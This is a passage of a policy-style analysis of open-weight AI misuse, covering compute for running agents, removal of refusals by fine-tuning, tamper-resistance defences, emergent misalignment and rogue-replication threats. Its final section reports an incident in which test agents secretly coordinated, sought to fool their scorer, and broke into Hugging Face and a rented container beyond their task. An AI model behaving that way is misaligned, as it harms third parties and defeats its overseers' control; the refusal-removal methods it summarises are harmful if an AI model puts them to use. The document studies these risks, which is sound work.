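The same approach may work for a model with a trillion parameters. A server with 768 GB of ordinary memory and no accelerator could hold the 4-bit version of Large 4, and it would need to read only 26 GB of active parameters for each token. If its memory delivers 400 GB per second, the bandwidth rule allows up to about 15 tokens per second. At a third of that speed, generating 50,000 tokens of reasoning would take less than three hours. Accelerator controls would not cover such a machine, though it would be far too slow for a misuser who needed 70 agents.

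Older data-centre chips are slower than new ones, but by less than their age suggests. The A100 dates from 2020 and is no longer a frontier accelerator, but the 80 GB version reads about 2 TB per second from memory, over 40% of the H200's rate. The table applies the same assumptions to several machines, with 100,000 tokens of context for each agent. Its prices are based on io.net's rates for the A100 and the H100, with the H100 rate standing in for the H200 because no H200 price was available.

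| Machine | Memory | Large 4 agents at once | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gaming card | 24 GB | None | Usually owned |
| Eight A100s, 4-bit weights | 640 GB | About 2 | $363 |
| Sixteen A100s, 4-bit weights | 1,280 GB | About 90, if the link between servers is fast | $726 |
| Eight H200s, 8-bit weights | 1,128 GB | About 3 | From $478 |
| Eight H200s, 4-bit weights | 1,128 GB | About 70 | From $478 |

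Two servers of six-year-old chips can thus do roughly the work of one newer server. If a limit covered only the newest generation of chips, someone who wanted to misuse the model would pay slightly more but could still run it.

### Twelve thousand visible GPUs

A misuser may prefer not to pay to rent GPUs. Between March and May 2026, researchers at Lava looked for servers whose GPU monitoring tool anyone on the internet could read without logging in. They found over 2,000 such servers at nearly 300 organisations, with more than 12,000 distinct GPUs between them, according to Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring*. The tool showed each GPU's model and how busy it was. About 44% of the GPUs were in the United States, and about 2,000 each were in Romania and China.

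At eight GPUs per server, 12,000 GPUs make 1,500 servers. If each could run 70 agents, together they could run 105,000. This is a very loose upper bound on what an intruder could get from them, because Lava saw the GPUs but did not show that anyone could take them over. The flaw it reported to Nvidia let a stranger crash the monitoring tool and perhaps slow down the machine, which is far less access than running a program on it would require. On some machines, a second exposed tool disclosed exact software versions, which would help an attacker look for a way in but would not provide one.

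The hardware was also more modest than the total suggests. The servers had six GPUs on average, so many must have had fewer than eight. Some held B300s, H200s and H100s, while others held consumer RTX 4090 and 5090 cards. Lava valued the hardware at $100 million, or about $8,300 per GPU. That is far below the price of an H100, so cheaper cards probably made up much of the total. Lava's total also combines four scans over several months, and some of the machines may never have been online at the same time.

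Even so, an intruder would not need many of them. If one in a hundred of the 1,500 notional servers were both suitable and easy to enter, those 15 machines could run about a thousand agents. The bound also leaves out machines that Lava could not detect, such as a new server that a thief starts with a stolen cloud login.

### What more computing buys

Extra compute lets a misuser run more agents and can also make each task more likely to succeed. The model can write out a longer chain of reasoning before it answers, or try the same task many times. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the improvement "inference gain". They write that extra compute at run time did little for earlier models but became effective once developers used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, to train models to reason.

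A weaker model can sometimes match a stronger one by using more compute when it runs. Goemans and colleagues cite a 4-billion-parameter model that matched OpenAI's much larger reasoning model o3-mini with the help of a method that combines many attempted answers. They also report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. At 2.5 times the tokens, a server that could otherwise run 70 agents could run only 28. A misuser who makes up for a weaker model this way needs more chips, which makes access to chips matter more.

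Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that rules based on training compute would miss a model that stays below the legal threshold and reaches a dangerous level of ability only when someone runs it at length. Ansari suggests that repeated sampling and longer reasoning could in some cases replace 99% of the training compute, but does not measure this.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. When *p* is 1%, that chance is 63% over 100 attempts and 95% over 300. If an attempt takes an hour, one server running 70 agents at once can finish 300 attempts within five hours.

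The formula also shows where compute stops helping. If the model lacks the knowledge to do a task, *p* is close to zero and even a million attempts may fail. Attempts by the same model are rarely independent, since it tends to repeat its mistakes. The misuser must also be able to recognise a success. An attacker can tell when a program has opened a locked system, but someone who asks for a thousand pathogen designs needs a laboratory, not more chips, to find out which would work. Each failed attempt against a real target may also alert the defender.

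A joint test by the British and US governments' AI institutes illustrates the first limit. They gave Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, a benchmark built on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. Kimi K3 did better than earlier open-weight models but could not complete the hardest stages and did far worse than the leading US models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. A misuser with many servers might get it somewhat further, but repetition alone probably would not close such a gap, and the better closed models can use extra compute too.

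### How far open models trail closed ones

A misuser with enough chips can still run only the models whose weights developers have released, so the gap between open and closed models is a second limit on misuse. Epoch AI measures this gap with an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, it estimated that the best open-weight models were on average three months behind the best closed ones. In May 2026, it put the average gap since January at four months, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

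General ability is a rough guide to misuse, and open-weight models appear to lag further behind closed models on computer attacks than on general ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models' hacking ability. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reported that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* (16 October 2026), is that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, is six to seven months behind. Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, so the two results do not show that the gap has widened again since July.

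Both estimates may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. Its data suggest that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The estimates could also be too high, because testers often reach open models through outside hosting companies, and a host that runs a model badly makes it look weaker than it is. A reasonable reading is that open models trail by four months to a year, with cyber ability towards the middle of that range.

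All of these numbers compare models at their release and exclude the time a misuser needs to obtain a server, remove the refusals or learn to direct agents. That might add days for a skilled group and could add much more for a novice.

### How long a limit on chips can last

The compute needed for a given ability falls over time because researchers find better methods and chipmakers build faster chips. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of this change. The access effect lets more people reach a given level of ability. The performance effect lets everyone, including the companies with the most compute, get more from the compute they already have. Those companies therefore tend to reach new abilities first, and others reach them later, when they cost less.

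Their paper is about training, but its argument also applies to running a model. Suppose a harmful task today requires a model that fills eight H200s. Better training and compression will in time fit the same ability into four, then two, then one. Ansari lists this movement onto consumer hardware as one reason rules for cloud providers cannot cover everything. Meanwhile, the companies with hundreds of thousands of chips will have moved on to newer models, which they could use to find and repair the flaws the older model exploits.

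If the compute needed for a task halves every *h* months, and a limit on chips holds people to a fraction 1/*F* of what the task needs today, the limit delays them by *h* × log<sub>2</sub>*F* months. For example, if people are limited to one chip and the task needs eight, the compute needed must halve three times before they can do it. That takes two years if each halving takes eight months, and one year if each takes four. Both rates are illustrative, and progress could be much less regular. Whatever the rate, making the limit twice as strict adds only the time of one more halving to the delay, but it may greatly increase the number of honest users affected.

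Rising prices could slow the spread. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. If that continues, the rent for chips may rise even as each task takes fewer of them. Higher rents would hurt a criminal who needs 72 servers much more than one who needs a single server for an afternoon.

Defenders can start preparing when a closed model first shows a dangerous ability. On cyber tasks, they have had about four to seven months before an open-weight model matched it. A limit on chips can extend that period only against attackers it keeps from getting the compute they need. As long as anyone can rent eight H200s, the limit won't delay an attacker from running the first 70 agents and can only slow the increase from 70 to several thousand.

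## How easily a model's refusals can be removed

A misuser who has found a server still needs a model that won't refuse dangerous requests. People can cheaply undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse them, and they often share the modified model for others to download. How much harm the modified model allows depends mainly on what the original model could do.

### A thin layer over what the model knows

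A language model gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, the long first phase of training, in which it learns to predict the next word of a text. The fine-tuning that teaches it to refuse comes later and is much shorter. It changes how the model responds but leaves most of its knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss a nerve agent may have been trained on dozens of chemistry papers about it, and its weights still hold what it learned from them.

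*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety methods applied after pretraining rarely change a model's knowledge deeply enough to stop further training from recovering it. The paper quotes earlier researchers who described the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

People who hold a model's weights can remove its refusals by fine-tuning the model, editing the weights directly or altering the model's internal signals while it runs. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may also weaken the refusals without noticing.

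### What removal costs

In 2023 a team led by Xiangyu Qi compromised the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, by fine-tuning it on ten examples through OpenAI's own service for less than $0.20. The team also broke the refusals of Llama 2, an open-weight model. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites the experiment as evidence that any model that customers can fine-tune has this weakness. The provider of a closed model can at least inspect the training data and withdraw the service. Gomes also reports a 2025 assessment by AISI, which found that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards and that existing protections against tampering were inadequate.

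In a more recent study, *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tampered with 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families in nine ways, trying 40 configurations of each. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on how fully, specifically and convincingly a model answered harmful requests. For each model, they kept the most harmful version that had lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge. Every model scored above 0.74, including five with special defences against tampering. A high score does not establish that the answers would work.

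Those 21 models have at most 8 billion parameters each, far fewer than models that fill a server. OpenAI's own staff tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, before its release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained it to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its score on a difficult science test. None of these researchers worked on a model with a trillion parameters, such as Mistral Large 4, which would need far more memory to train.

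Removing a model's refusals takes little computing. O'Brien and colleagues ran one of the longest attacks in this literature, training a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two H200s. At the $2.49 an hour that io.net quotes for an H100, the run would cost about $85. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the run used about 1.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP, or about one 800,000th of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. Training on a few dozen examples would take far less. Gomes points out that European guidelines place a developer's duties only on people who modify a model significantly, and that removing refusals takes too little computing to count as significant.

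Most misusers can avoid even this expense because, as Wallace and colleagues note, "uncensored" versions of many open models are already public. The developer of the hacking tool that Sysdig observed in June 2026 requested one of them by name, a version of Llama 3.3 without its refusals. Once one person has removed a model's refusals, anyone else can copy the file. Controls on accelerators are therefore unlikely to prevent the removal, and can only affect who runs the resulting model and how many copies they run.

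### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called tampering attack resistance (TAR). They first suppress the model's dangerous knowledge with an existing technique and then train the model against simulated attackers. In each round, the algorithm fine-tunes the model on dangerous material for 64 steps, each of which is one small adjustment of the weights. It measures how much knowledge the attack recovered, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attempt recovers less. The calculation also penalises any loss of general ability:

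minimise over θ: λ × average of L<sub>safety</sub>(attack(θ)) + L<sub>general</sub>(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack. L<sub>safety</sub> is large when the attack succeeds, and L<sub>general</sub> is large when the model has become worse at harmless tasks. λ sets the balance between them.

The choice of L<sub>safety</sub> was crucial. When Tamirisa and colleagues rewarded the model for making the attacker's errors as large as possible, it resisted only the first few steps of an attack. When they instead rewarded it for spreading its predictions evenly over all possible next words, it eventually resisted all 64 steps of the simulated attack.

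They then attacked the finished models in up to 26 ways, usually for 500 steps. They tested the models' dangerous knowledge with multiple-choice questions on related but less sensitive facts, on which random guessing would score 25%. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Llama-3-8B.

| Subject | No safeguard | TAR before attacks | TAR after attacks | Best other method after attacks | General knowledge without and with TAR |
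|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 and 54.7 |
| Chemistry | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 and 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 and 60.7 |

TAR kept most of its effect in biology, while the other methods lost most of theirs. But TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer whose model has to compete with others. It also protected refusals much less effectively than restrictions on knowledge. After tampering, attempts to get harmful answers succeeded 64% of the time with TAR, compared with 72.5% for an ordinary model trained to refuse.

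Later tests were less favourable. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, which tries to replace the model's internal representations of harmful material with random noise. They used the original authors' models and code and repeated the attacks with the training examples in a different random order. This change alone sometimes defeated both defences. In some settings, the worst of five runs left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. Small changes to the training software or the wording of the test questions also altered the results.

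Qi and colleagues compare such a defence to a safe with a burglary rating. One common rating certifies that a safe can resist an expert with ordinary tools for 15 minutes, so buyers know not to expect more. They want developers of safeguards to state equally precise limits. They accept that an imperfect defence may still make attacks harder.

An attacker can also train for longer. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga et al., 2026) surveys fifteen defences and sorts them by what they are meant to deny the attacker. Some are meant to keep the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn but are meant to make its general ability collapse at the same time, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is useless. In both groups, the developer prepares the model for a limited attack, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated training run, but nothing holds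 an attacker who has the weights to that limit.

They tested six of the defences, not including TAR, on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In each run, they trained a model at one of three speeds, going through 9,000 harmful examples three times. In all 72 defended runs, the model ended up more harmful than it began. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest speed, the defended models' final harmfulness was within 0.013 of the unprotected model's, again on a scale from 0 to 1. One defence did keep harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and in some runs the model lost general ability as it became more harmful.

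Preparing a model to withstand a longer attack doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker sees the released model before choosing how long to train. Making the attack harder also offers limited protection, because one skilled person can remove a model's refusals and publish the modified model for thousands of others. To be useful against misuse in general, a defence would have to stop the most capable person who is willing to share the result.

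### Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining

Attackers have a harder job if the model never learned the dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues at AISI and the research group EleutherAI tested this by pretraining models from scratch on filtered text. The filter first checked each document for listed terms that are common in writing about biological threats. It kept documents with fewer than two of these terms, which made up more than 90% of the total. In one version, a small language model trained on examples labelled by experts then decided which of the other documents to discard. A stricter version discarded them all. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

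The resulting models did about as well as an unfiltered model on general tests and much worse on questions related to biological threats. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to train the missing knowledge into the filtered models, in the $85 run described earlier. The models still lacked most of it after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of training, whereas attackers had usually undone earlier defences within several hundred steps. Ordinary fine-tuning on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, although it quickly undid the other defences in the same experiment.

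O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that ten thousand steps is not much in absolute terms. Someone who can run a hundred steps can usually run many more. The researchers expect the shortage of good training material to be the larger obstacle. The documents for their attack came from a research project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests, and the material was only a fairly harmless stand-in for real weapons knowledge. An attacker would have to find or write material on real weapons, which would stop many individuals but probably not a state with its own weapons scientists.

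The protection failed when the questioner supplied the missing information. With a relevant scientific abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered questions about it nearly as well as the unfiltered model. An agent that can search the web could find such text itself. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds less in that case, because a person could use the same search tool directly. But the model may still help a novice understand the technical papers.

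A second defence, circuit breaking, partly fills this gap. It trains the model so that dangerous text disrupts its internal processing, which makes the model worse at using such text even when it is supplied. Combining filtering with circuit breaking withstood more kinds of attack than filtering alone, but none of the models resisted attackers who fine-tuned them and then supplied the text.

Filtering training data also protects only against misuse that needs rare and precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that other researchers' models trained on text filtered for toxic content did not consistently resist tampering better than unfiltered models. They suspect that a model needs no special facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. The same should be true of fraud, since a model that can write ordinary letters can also write fraudulent ones. *To Defend Against Cyber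 Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that the danger of computer attacks comes from models' general reasoning and programming skill. A developer could delete every published exploit from the training data and still produce a model able to work out new ones.

It is also unclear how well filtering works on a large commercial model. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pretraining data for hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues trained both gpt-oss and o4-mini, a closed model that had received the full datasets, not to refuse. The two then did about equally well on biology tests. This does not contradict the results of O'Brien and colleagues, who removed every document their filter caught, whereas gpt-oss could still learn from the remaining half of those datasets. But the models in *Deep Ignorance*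 were small and deliberately undertrained, and the tests were multiple-choice. It is not known whether the method would work on a model a hundred times larger, which can infer much more from the data that remains.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good training software, specialised data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but who could not build such a model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system to remove the refusals from gpt-oss-120b, then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

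They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High" capability, its label for models that significantly increase the risk of severe harm. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

For biology, they trained the model to search the web and to work through specialist questions and faulty laboratory procedures, which improved it considerably. On a written test about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version exceeded the experts' score of about 20%. It still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even after training on that task. On OpenAI's four biology tests, it beat o3 by one point on one and did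 worse on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the retrained model averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

For cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 contest puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system, but this made little difference. The retrained model still scored below o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated network intrusions without hints. Even after the extra training, it mismanaged its time, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three-quarters of the professional-level ones. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but probably not against a live system.

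According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's internal safety group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High capability in either field. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well as gpt-oss. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

OpenAI had an interest in a reassuring answer, since it had built the model and wanted to release it. Still, its staff tried harder to make the model dangerous than most outsiders could have, and they described several ways they might have fallen short. Their training data was limited, their agents used simple tools, and they did not try to restore the biology documents missing from pretraining. They also did not modify the three rival open models, so the comparison probably understated how capable an attacker could make those models and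 overstated how much gpt-oss added to the risk.

### Does cheap removal make a model dangerous?

It is well established that a model's refusals can be removed easily, but concluding from this that open-weight models are dangerous also requires showing that the refusals were blocking something harmful. In the gpt-oss biology tests, refusals had kept the model from giving answers that beat the experts' score, but in the cybersecurity tests the released model never refused the tasks, so removing its refusals did not help attackers.

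Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge, and doing it carelessly can damage its existing abilities. When Hossain and colleagues dropped their limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models scored higher for harmfulness but may have become too incompetent to give practical help. The gpt-oss result suggests that a skilled attacker can usually avoid this damage. But a weak model is still weak without its refusals. It can write spam and abuse, but the answers it gives a would-be poisoner may well be wrong.

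The danger of a release also depends on its marginal risk, which is the harm that a new model makes possible beyond what existing models, search engines and textbooks already allow. In August 2025, someone who wanted an open-weight model to help with biology could already download DeepSeek R1-0528 or Kimi K2. Withholding gpt-oss would have denied that person a small improvement, while also keeping a useful model from everyone else. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open model after publishing it.

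Marginal risk is a sensible way to judge one release, but it works badly for a long series. Suppose each new open model scores four points higher than the last on a test of dangerous knowledge. Every developer can truthfully report a small marginal risk, yet after five releases the best open model scores twenty points higher than before. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise developers to consider absolute risk as well, meaning what someone could do by misusing the model, regardless of the alternatives.

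Models' absolute level of ability in biology has been rising. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a closed system released in July 2025, as High in biology, as a precaution. If open models trail closed ones by four months to a year, as the previous section estimated, open models of similar ability should have appeared between late 2025 and the summer of 2026. This estimate is based on general ability, and the lag in biology could be longer. Still, the gpt-oss result is weak evidence about the open models of late 2026.

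Few developers have published comparable tests of their own models. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), written shortly before OpenAI's gpt-oss study, found no sign in public documents that the leading open-weight developers thoroughly tested their models after removing the safeguards. OpenAI's study is an exception, but other developers don't have to follow its example. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) observes that one company can release a model that another would consider too dangerous.

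Özcan and colleagues also wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and they warned against treating this as evidence of safety. It is still some evidence, because unrestricted models had been free to download for years by then, and if they had made mass harm easy, someone would probably have caused it. But that record comes from weaker models, so it is much less informative about a model that can guide a novice through the steps where earlier ones failed.

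A mistake about an open-weight model would be permanent, since nobody can recall the released copies or, as Zhuo and colleagues point out, update their safeguards. Those copies may also become more useful to attackers over time, as people build better tools around them and find ways to get more out of each run. A test before release can therefore show only the minimum that attackers will eventually be able to do. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that safeguards inside the model will probably not be enough, since the risk depends partly on the resources and aims of people the developer does not control.

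## Misaligned models and agents that acquire compute

Unlike an unrestricted model, which does harm only when someone asks it to, a misaligned model tends to favour harm without being asked. If it could also act on its own, it might obtain the compute to keep itself running. Training an open-weight model on a few thousand examples is enough to make it misaligned in a limited way. AI agents can also break into other organisations' computers. OpenAI's agents did so in July 2026, though apparently to pass a test rather than to run copies of themselves.

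### Obedient models and hostile ones

Removing a model's refusals does not by itself make it hostile. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request. They asked it 44 questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model marked 7% of its answers as misaligned, meaning that they showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. These answers fell in a few narrow areas, such as replies to vulnerable users, and the GPT-4o version showed no general malice.

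Someone who removes an open-weight model's refusals should therefore usually get a model that follows their instructions. But one common way to remove refusals is to train the model on harmful answers, and training on bad answers in one subject can change a model's behavior across other subjects.

### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. Their training set had 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. Models fine-tuned on it gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from China.

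Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets, one of secure code and one of insecure code requested for educational purposes. Neither produced the effect, so flawed code alone is not enough to cause it. The effect seems to depend on whether the answer harms a user who did not ask for a flaw.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Models trained on correct answers stayed aligned, but those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, more so than models trained on insecure code. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, an ordinary GPT-4o suggested freelance work and selling valuables,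 while a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank, according to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025).

Two of their results are discouraging for large open-weight models. Among models big enough to give coherent answers, misalignment generally increased with size. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, the version without refusals became considerably more misaligned than the ordinary one. Whether a model had refusals made little difference in plain fine-tuning on written examples.

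### Personas inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the training had changed. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal signals into features, each of which tends to correspond to a recognisable idea or style. They measured the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the harmful fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most. They strengthened each of these features in the original model and weakened it in the misaligned ones to see which ones affected behaviour. They then looked up the passages of training text that activated the most influential features.

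The most influential feature responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers. Weakening it almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but worked less well in the model trained on bad legal advice. The likely explanation is that a model learns in pretraining to imitate many kinds of speaker, and that training on wrong answers strengthens the part that imitates bad ones. OpenAI's later post *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* found that this training also weakens other features, and that reactivating some of those can make the model behave normally again.

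These experiments used OpenAI's own models, but the mechanism also exists in open-weight ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four of them in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening a single feature made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting features in misaligned models brought the rate nearly back to normal. They also searched a million web documents from an open training dataset for text connected with these features, and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agents. Anyone who downloads the weights can make such adjustments. Turner and colleagues have also released open-weight models that already show the effect, for other researchers to study.

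### How easily it could happen in practice

Deliberately misaligning an open-weight model would cost very little. A training set of 6,000 examples, at about 500 tokens each, comes to three million tokens. That is about a hundredth of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their $85 attack on filtered models, so misaligning a model of the same size would cost about a dollar. A model with a trillion parameters would cost much more to train, but it might not need more examples.

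Broad misalignment is less likely to arise by accident. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the degree of misalignment depended on the proportion of wrong answers in the training data. Training on text written by people, rather than by a model told to be wrong, produced broad misalignment only if it also made the model slightly incoherent or the model was already slightly misaligned. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own somewhat unreliable customer records would probably not make it broadly misaligned.

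The effect is also easy to reverse. When OpenAI took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code, its misalignment score fell to 0% after 120 examples. This helps a developer who notices the problem, and Wang and colleagues suggest monitoring the persona features for early warning. Neither helps when someone wants the model misaligned, or downloads a misaligned copy and never tests it.

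### Answers are not plans

All these scores come from answers to individual questions. An agent trying to obtain compute would have to pursue that aim through hundreds of steps, and a tendency to recommend bank robbery is weak evidence that a model would do this. Wang and colleagues also leave out one of the most relevant signs, a desire for more power. They don't count an answer that expresses this desire as misaligned unless it is also malicious or promotes something illegal or unethical.

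The highest rate of misaligned answers that Vetter and colleagues reached was 62%. If each step of a task were misaligned independently at that rate, the chance of ten misaligned steps in a row would be 0.62<sup>10</sup>, or less than 1%. Real steps are not independent, because an agent reads its own earlier output before it continues, and a malicious first step could make a malicious second step more likely. The published scores are not enough to determine whether this effect is strong enough to make long runs of misaligned steps likely.

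A less noticed experiment by Wang and colleagues may better reflect how real agents behave. They trained a model that cheated on real programming tasks to get a higher score. The model became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, though not broadly malicious. A model could therefore score well on the 44 questions and still be unsafe to run unsupervised on a difficult task.

### Agents that copy themselves

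In the rogue-replication threat model, an AI agent runs copies of itself on machines that its developer does not control. The agent must obtain the model's weights, compute, and either money or stolen credentials, then get a copy running, keep its access to the machine and avoid shutdown. METR, a non-profit that tests how well AI models can act on their own, analysed this threat in 2024. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups of copies that took care to hide. METR nevertheless gave lower priority to a specific test threshold for this threat than to tests of general autonomy and the ability to adapt.

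A model could start such a process without being misaligned. Someone could tell an unrestricted model to spread as widely as possible, and it would obey. An agent with an ordinary task might also seek more machines to help it finish. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, which discusses METR's 2026 study of whether agents could start unauthorised copies inside AI companies, traces the motive to training. Developers reward models for solving problems by whatever means they can find, and agents often cheated in elaborate ways on METR's hardest tests.

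The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured some of the necessary skills with RepliBench, a set of 20 tests that include passing the know-your-customer checks of financial services and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By the summer of 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

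The tests are simplified and controlled, and the institute considered those models unlikely to succeed in real conditions. An agent would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed. If four steps each had an independent 60% chance of working, the whole sequence would have about a 13% chance. An agent could retry a failed step, but every failure would give someone another chance to notice it. The models did best at obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble getting a copy to run on the new machine and keeping their access to it. The institute had seen no model attempt to replicate spontaneously.

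Those results cover models released up to October 2025. Newer models are better at working alone for long periods, so the weak scores on the later steps are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

The best evidence about newer agents comes from a test that went wrong. On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given flaw in a program and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do.

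METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to leave messages in a shared software store. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to generate the hidden strings without exploiting the flaws. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each string, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have just submitted the strings.

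While searching for information about the scorer, the agents turned to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found login tokens that its users had accidentally exposed online, then found flaws in Hugging Face's software. About 700 agents joined the attack, and they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their assigned task. OpenAI's technical report says the agents ran their own programs on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and went from control of one worker to administrator access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also broke into a container, an isolated part of a server, that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal, and used it to relay their traffic.

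About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a closed research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a hosted model available to the public. The attack therefore shows what strong closed models can do without their usual filters, but provides little direct evidence about today's open-weight models.

Neither METR's timeline nor OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes an agent copying a model's weights to a machine it had entered, or running a model there. The agents used other people's computing power to relay requests, run attack programs and collect data, while the models behind them kept running on accelerators that OpenAI controlled. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR could not establish why, but thinks something outside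 the agents ended their runs. An agent that depends on its developer's accelerators stops when the developer ends the run, even if it has administrator access to another company's servers.

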